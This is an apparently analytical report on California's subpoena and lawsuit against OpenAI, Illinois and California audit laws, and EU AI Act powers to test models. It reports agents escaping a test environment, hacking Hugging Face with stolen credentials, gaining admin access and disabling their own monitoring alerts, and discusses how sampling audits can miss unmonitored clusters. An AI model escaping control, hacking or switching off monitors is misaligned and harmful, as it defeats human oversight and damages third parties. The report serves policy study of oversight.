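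A 2026 Supreme Court decision gives some subpoena recipients another way to resist. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious organisation that runs pregnancy centres and opposes abortion, for information about its donors, among other things. First Choice argued in federal court that the demand violated its freedom of association. The lower courts told it to wait because no state court had yet enforced the subpoena. The Supreme Court allowed the federal challenge to go ahead, without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful.

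The decision is of limited use to an AI developer. First Choice could show that donors might stop giving if the state learned their names, but a request for server logs seems unlikely to cause a comparable injury. A developer might have a stronger case if the state subpoenaed information about its political donations or its dealings with advocacy groups. However, even a weak federal case could delay an investigation.

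### What OpenAI was asked and what it gave

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days in July 2026. California alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. State attorneys general complained in a joint letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

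It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state could argue that the agents' escape fits that description, and OpenAI could reply that it happened during a hacking test. Any report would be confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the company filed one.

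Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena on 30 September. He made it public on 1 October, as Grande reported in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. The inquiry therefore extended beyond the week of the attack, the only period covered by the independent review that OpenAI commissioned. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

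The state gives a very different account of what followed. In its complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These described only some of the incidents, and in general terms. The state says OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Bonta's office says the company has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*. The office has not published the questions, so outsiders cannot judge how reasonable they were.

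During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, the state alleges. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, so nobody could have learned the figure from OpenAI's reports. But it is OpenAI's own count, and the public does not know what the company counted as losing control. Some of the cases may have been trivial. IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and Bonta's phrase, "80 known incidents", does not specify how severe each one was.

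It is too early to say that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Companies commonly negotiate over a large subpoena and produce documents in batches, and the lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the subpoena was served. Some redactions may also have protected other victims or concealed flaws that nobody had yet fixed. But OpenAI had been investigating the attack since July and had already written detailed reports about it, so it could presumably have supplied a list of the 80 incidents with dates, models and consequences fairly quickly. If it sent blog posts instead of such a list, the state has a reasonable complaint.

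### The lawsuit

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, while ignoring or missing signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation,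 for example accessing non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. IBTimes UK adds that agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The other claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing. This is an ambitious use of an old doctrine, but California's courts have extended it before. Decades after lead paint was applied in homes, they held companies liable for promoting that use.

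The state's complaint cites OpenAI's own report from early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If an agent can turn off the monitor, a company's monitoring figures may be incomplete, and even proof that staff dealt with every alert is not very reassuring. An investigator would have to compare the alerts with a separate record that the agent could not alter.

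The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance, but not SB 53. Press accounts also describe only claims under those two laws. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it rely on violations of other statutes to show that a business practice is unlawful. But Bonta did not bring a separate claim for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million.

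He has not said why. One plausible reason is that SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, and its rule against misleading statements is limited to those risks. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge a misleading claim about ordinary testing without connecting it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That law can also cover conduct from before 2026. If this explanation is correct, the first big case about a frontier developer's safety practices has had to rely on a different law from the one California wrote for such cases.

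The fines may be small, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Courts can also use other measures, such as the number of people who saw a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through the alleged misconduct.

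A court order could matter more, because it might give California an outside examination that SB 53 does not provide. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge who granted that might also require regular reports or appoint someone to check compliance. The lawsuit is also useful sooner, during discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. The state can then ask for the documents it says it did not get, and a judge can penalise a refusal, though OpenAI can contest the scope of those requests too.

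OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have said their systems also hacked into places they should not have. This does not answer the allegation that OpenAI held back information, though it may be a good argument for investigating the other two companies as well. Pusateri's statement that OpenAI "engaged constructively" denies the allegation but gives no details. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

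### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its reorganisation. Bonta's approval came with the agreement, which included security commitments and an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The committee answers to the nonprofit and can stop a model's release.

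These terms mostly concern how OpenAI governs itself. None of the publicly reported terms lets state officials test a model, read its logs or visit the company's premises. Bonta could enforce the agreement if OpenAI broke a commitment, but he would first have to learn of the breach.

Bonta can also use section 12588 of the Government Code, which lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and require people to appear with its books and papers. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls the business, so Bonta could ask what the safety committee knew about the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. The minutes might show whether the committee asked hard questions or learned of most incidents from the newspapers. This power would not help him with Google or Anthropic, since no charity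 controls either company.

### Demands from other authorities

OpenAI faces several overlapping investigations, which differ in subject and legal force. On 4 August a coalition of attorneys general sent it the joint letter about the attack, which OpenAI could legally ignore. The coalition asked the company to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

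Alabama went further on 24 August, when its Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) relies on the state's consumer-protection law and orders OpenAI to appear with documents. It defines OpenAI to include the Foundation, subsidiaries, board members and employees, so the company cannot easily avoid a question by saying that another part of the group holds the answer.

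On 12 June, a month before the attack, the largest coalition, made up of 42 attorneys general, served a subpoena about OpenAI's business practices and their effect on users. Its subjects include advertising, health data, children, older people and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The subpoena may produce useful documents about how OpenAI weighs safety against growth, but it was not aimed at agents escaping from a test environment.

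The FTC's October subpoenas cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so they may show whether OpenAI's problems are as common in the industry as Pusateri says. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that reports that the federal inquiry would likely escalate came a day before California announced its subpoena. Each authority has to draft its own questions and argue over its own redactions, and none can count on seeing what another has obtained.

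Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party supervision, among other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would be closer to continuing oversight than a subpoena is.

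## Independent audits under state law in Illinois and California

Under SB 53, California's officials mostly have to trust a developer's safety disclosures unless the attorney general opens an investigation. Illinois added a routine check with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has begun to regulate auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire them.

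### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same thresholds as California's law. The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers and starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10 of the Act. That section largely repeats SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so the required audit does not cover it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would look at that process, but need not check that the company reported every incident to the state.

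The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company may impose security rules, such as a ban on taking notes or copying documents, or a requirement to read them on its premises. These rules protect information that could help a hacker or a competitor, but they could also make the auditor's work hard to check later. PCAOB inspectors judge a financial audit from the auditor's working papers, and an auditor who was not allowed to copy anything would have few of them.

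Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. CNHI reported that legislators clarified who could do the work after the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Even so, an auditor needs no licence, and the company does not need the state's approval for its choice.

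The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

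Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. By contrast, a UK regulator that orders a section 166 review gets the expert's full findings.

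If a company skips the audit, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. KPMG's special audit of Wirecard reportedly cost €10 million, so a developer might save money by paying the fine instead of commissioning an equally thorough audit. It would probably want to avoid the bad publicity of skipping the audit, but it could also do that with a cheap and superficial one.

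### Compliance with the company's own framework

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, though the auditor mostly verifies that the company did what it said it would do.

Suppose a framework commits a company to testing each new model on a set of hacking tasks and adding safeguards if the model completes 80% of them. The auditor can check that the tests took place, that staff recorded the right score, and that any required safeguards were in place before release. If a model that completes 40% of the tasks is already dangerous, the company can still release it without those safeguards and comply with the framework. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its thresholds, but does not prescribe them. As under SB 53, the company can raise the threshold to 90% if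 it publishes its reasons. A favourable audit report therefore does not mean that the framework is adequate or the model safe.

Checking compliance still takes judgment. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told an Illinois committee that the state would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports her point, since an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI or its critics had read the company's framework correctly.

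Financial auditors also make subjective judgments, such as whether a borrower will repay a doubtful loan, but they have far more guidance. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning in accounting but not yet in AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage.

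### Sampling the monitoring records

A hypothetical claim that a company monitors 99% of its agents' actions illustrates how much an auditor can learn from a sample. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the company's framework instead promises to monitor at least 99% of agents' sessions, where a session is one agent's work on one task. The auditor picks sessions at random from the company's logs and checks whether the monitor reviewed each one.

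If a proportion *p* of all sessions went unreviewed, the chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds no unreviewed sessions in a sample of 60 can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 5% of all sessions. This is not enough to confirm the company's claimed limit of 1%, since a monitor that missed 3% of sessions would still pass this check about one time in six.

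To support the 99% figure with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 300 sessions without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible when a sample contains no failures. If the auditor finds one failure, the sample has to grow to about 473 sessions. A company that only just keeps its promise will usually be unable to prove it this way, because an auditor would expect three failures in 300 sessions if exactly 1% went unreviewed.

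Checking 300 sessions should be affordable for a large developer, but a random sample can easily miss failures that are concentrated in one place. If one cluster of machines has no monitor and runs 0.5% of all sessions, the 99% claim is still true, and a random sample of 300 would miss that cluster about 22% of the time. If the company uses that cluster for its most dangerous experiments, the overall percentage hardly matters. The auditor could sample each cluster separately or concentrate on the riskiest work, as PCAOB inspectors do.

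Sampling the logs cannot reveal a session that nobody logged. Accountants face a similar problem when they look for sales or debts missing from a company's books, so they start from outside evidence, such as delivery notes, and check that each item appears in the accounts. An AI auditor could start from records of computing use, or from the list of passwords and access keys issued to agents, and look for activity that has no matching log.

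An auditor in Illinois could reasonably ask for those records, but the Act does not require this kind of test. A company whose framework commits it only to monitoring logged sessions could also argue that the other records are irrelevant to its compliance.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues designed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

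AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which the auditor can mainly report on the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, which the paper presents as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company.

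At the two higher levels, which are not yet feasible, auditors would take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine all relevant systems and processes. Only an AAL-4 audit would rule out serious deception.

The access an auditor needs depends on the audit's level and subject. It can include the internal workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Proposals for handling the most sensitive material include letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. An auditor who used a summary would also have to establish that it was reliable.

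To check the monitoring claim, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of agents and test whether the monitor works on them. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to compare that list with the computing records and might find agents missing from the list. Probably only an AAL-4 audit could rule out the possibility that the company had hidden a cluster and altered the records.

The Illinois law does not specify an assurance level. The audit it requires covers controls across the company, as an AAL-2 audit does, but an auditor could conduct it mostly by reading policies and talking to managers. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should often be able to recognise a superficial audit, unless the company redacts that description.

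A yearly audit may also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and new releases and serious incidents to trigger further reviews. Illinois requires neither, and a developer may release several models between audits.

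### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote one of them, said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out an audit and how. Neither law requires a developer to undergo one, despite the CBS headline.

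Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

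SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, offers auditors an additional, voluntary status. The agency can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organisation" if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the right methods for this. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an organisation over problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

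An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission on AI standards and defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law has no such commission and defines a covered audit only in terms of compliance with state law.

SB 813 requires designated organisations to report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding, but not on what they found at any company. Developers have a modest incentive to hire one of these organisations, because an audit carried out under a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. However, a company that wants an audit for its legal defence will prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find many problems.

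On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. California could therefore have a list of approved verifiers shortly before the first Illinois audits, although Illinois does not require companies to choose from it.

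### Auditors' dependence on developers

Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again.

Rif Saurous of METR, one of the two organisations that analysed the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Saurous's reason was that evaluators want the companies to keep working with them. A rule about fees does little to relieve that pressure, because even an evaluator that charged nothing would need access to the companies' models. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor may have only a handful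 of potential clients, which adds to the pressure. None of this shows that METR or anyone else has softened a report.

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Evaluators would gain business from a large auditing market, so the group's account of that market's weaknesses is more persuasive than its confidence that private auditors can do most of the auditing.

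AB 1405 adopts some of these ideas. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law dropped this. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer, which may pay much better, can therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

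Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's results are a good argument for such a body, since its inspectors have found many deficient audits even at firms that knew to expect annual inspections. California's agency can investigate alleged violations, but the official summary of AB 1405 does not mention routine inspections of auditors' work. SB 315 does not provide for them either.

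### California's proposals for compulsory oversight

Newsom's September order also required the state's experts to consider whether California should go further. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the ideas included placing a verification organisation inside each frontier developer to conduct regular audits, and having such an organisation verify the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

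The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and regulation. The report's recommendations have no legal force.

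| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Enacted; auditors must register from 2029 | Not law |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Main criteria | The Act and the company's own framework | Existing state law | Baseline standards set by the state |
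| Who may do the work | Any competent auditor without a financial interest | Registered auditors, who may also seek designation | Licensed verification organisations |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | Possibly state officials |

The main limitation of the Illinois audit is that a company can pass by keeping to lax thresholds of its own. The proposal for state standards, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would remove this limitation if the state set the thresholds, such as the one for dangerous hacking ability. The state would then need people who knew where to set them, and would have to revise them as models improved.

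Licensing would give the state more control over auditors than the present register does. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that the state be able to revoke the licence of a verification organisation that lacks independence or technical skill. It also asks the state to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would more directly address the pressure Saurous described than any rule about fees would. As in a section 166 review where the FCA appoints the expert, the developer could not drop an auditor for being critical, though the auditor might still want to stay on good terms with the developer for the sake of other research.

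The report suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it would make the most thorough audits more expensive, which could work against the report's other recommendations.

Several of the proposals go beyond auditing. An auditor can only report a problem, but the proposals would let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research. Other changes would give investigators better information. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

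From 7 December 2026, legislators can introduce bills based on the report. Newsom is about to leave office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign or veto them. A bill would also have to specify how much of a verifier's report officials may read. If they received only a redacted copy, they would learn little more than the public, even if the state had assigned the verifier.

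## The European Commission's access to AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had an express power under the EU's AI Act to test a frontier developer's models. The California and Illinois laws give state officials no such express power. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights and fine a company that refuses. Its powers to examine the company itself are much weaker, and so far it appears to have used only written questions.

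The Act applies to any company (a "provider") that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises providers' duties. All providers must document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also test for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

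### From a written question to a fine

Article 91 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, demand the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office does not have to suspect a breach to make a request, but the request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. The provider must reply, but it writes the reply itself and chooses which records to consult.

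If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk in the EU, even without an earlier request or a suspected breach (European Commission, *Article 92*). A "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, would usually prompt this kind of evaluation. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it does not need their consent.

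Before demanding access, the AI Office can invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests, safeguards and other procedures. This is the closest Article 92 comes to an examination of a company's practices, but the Act sets no fine for declining the dialogue. To make the answers compulsory, the AI Office would have to put the same questions in an Article 91 request.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter, much as it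 does in competition cases.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it could be a much larger share of turnover, such as 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

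The same maximum fine applies to a provider that ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer or denies access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate in order to hide a serious breach. SB 53, by contrast, has no penalty for refusing a test, and it caps fines at $1 million.

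### What access can include

Article 92 itself mentions only source code, application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends queries to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers. For each evaluation that needs access, the Commission must issue a decision setting out the form of access, the conditions and the deadline. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and can include:

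- queries through an API, which show how the model responds to an ordinary customer;
- internal access, for example to a version without the filters that block dangerous requests;
- the source code and the weights, with which testers could retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system while someone is using it, which testers can inspect and change, for example to study what the model computes before it answers.

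The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The examples above are illustrative because the regulation lists the types of access but not how testers would use them.

A provider must not hamper the evaluation through technical limits. The Commission can set minimum standards for the speed of the connection and the number of queries it can handle. If an evaluation needed 100,000 queries and the provider allowed only one every ten seconds, the testers would wait more than 11 days for results they could otherwise have in hours.

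The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the testers do, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass them, or work out which risk the officials suspected. But logs also help a security team notice when someone is copying the weights, so switching them all off would make theft harder to detect. The limit leaves room for a compromise in which the provider might, for instance, record who connected and how much data left its systems, but not the questions or the answers.

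### Experts, urgent orders and the right to reply

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

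The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, but does not automatically exclude experts who have had them. This is probably sensible, since a strict ban could leave the Commission with independent experts who had never tested a comparable model. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that many of those who are gained their experience by working with the developers. The Commission will sometimes have to choose between expertise and independence, and the regulation does not specify how much weight to give each.

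The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission could use this power if, for example, a company released a model with dangerous hacking abilities after skipping its risk assessment. If the company had complied with the Act and the model was still dangerous, the Commission would have to go through an evaluation and Article 93, which would take longer.

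Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file if they agree not to share its contents with their client. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for access, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

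Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported that a March 2026 draft would have given companies only 14 days to reply. The draft would also have let the Commission make a provider "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, while the final version requires only that the provider disable them. The draft called for "timely and effective" access, and the final version calls for access "without undue delay" and within a deadline fixed in the decision. These changes are modest, and the Commission kept the provisions that a developer would probably most have wanted to remove, including access to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything available to employees.

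### Staff, internal decisions and unreleased models

Employee-level access might let the Commission check a claim that automated monitoring reviews 99% of internal agents' actions, because the engineers who run the monitor can read its logs. One purpose of an evaluation is to find out whether a provider is meeting its duties, which include reducing systemic risks. The Commission could argue that it cannot judge this without the logs.

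A provider would have a good argument against giving the Commission records of what a company's AI agents did. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the implementing regulation refers to the elements of that model. A record of agents' actions is not obviously an element of the model that drives them. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot extend the power the Act grants, so a court might reject a broad reading of "employee-level" access. The Court of Justice of the EU has not ruled on the point.

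The Commission could avoid the dispute by demanding the logs, or a suitable sample of them, under Article 91. But the provider would then select and send the data, so officials could not look for missing agents as an inspector would.

Articles 90 to 94 do not give the Commission the power to question employees. If an on-call engineer ignored an alarm, the Commission can ask the company what happened, but it cannot summon the engineer. It also cannot attend the meeting at which managers decide whether a model is safe to release. It can demand any existing minutes and messages as additional information if it needs them to assess compliance. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which an engineer could use to report the incident.

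Stan reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU, but the Act is less clear on this. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, adds that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

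There is, however, a reasonable case for examining a model that a company is about to release in the EU. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The power to keep a model off the market would be of little use if it began only after the launch. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, as Arab48 reports. These arguments are much less persuasive for a model that stays inside the company, where it may write code, run experiments or help to train its successor.

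### Power to enter premises

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines. Article 69 lets Commission officials enter offices, copy records, question staff, and require explanations of algorithms and business practices. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no similar inspection power.

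The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the new inspection powers may not close this gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 75a, which lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the inspection powers to those in competition law.

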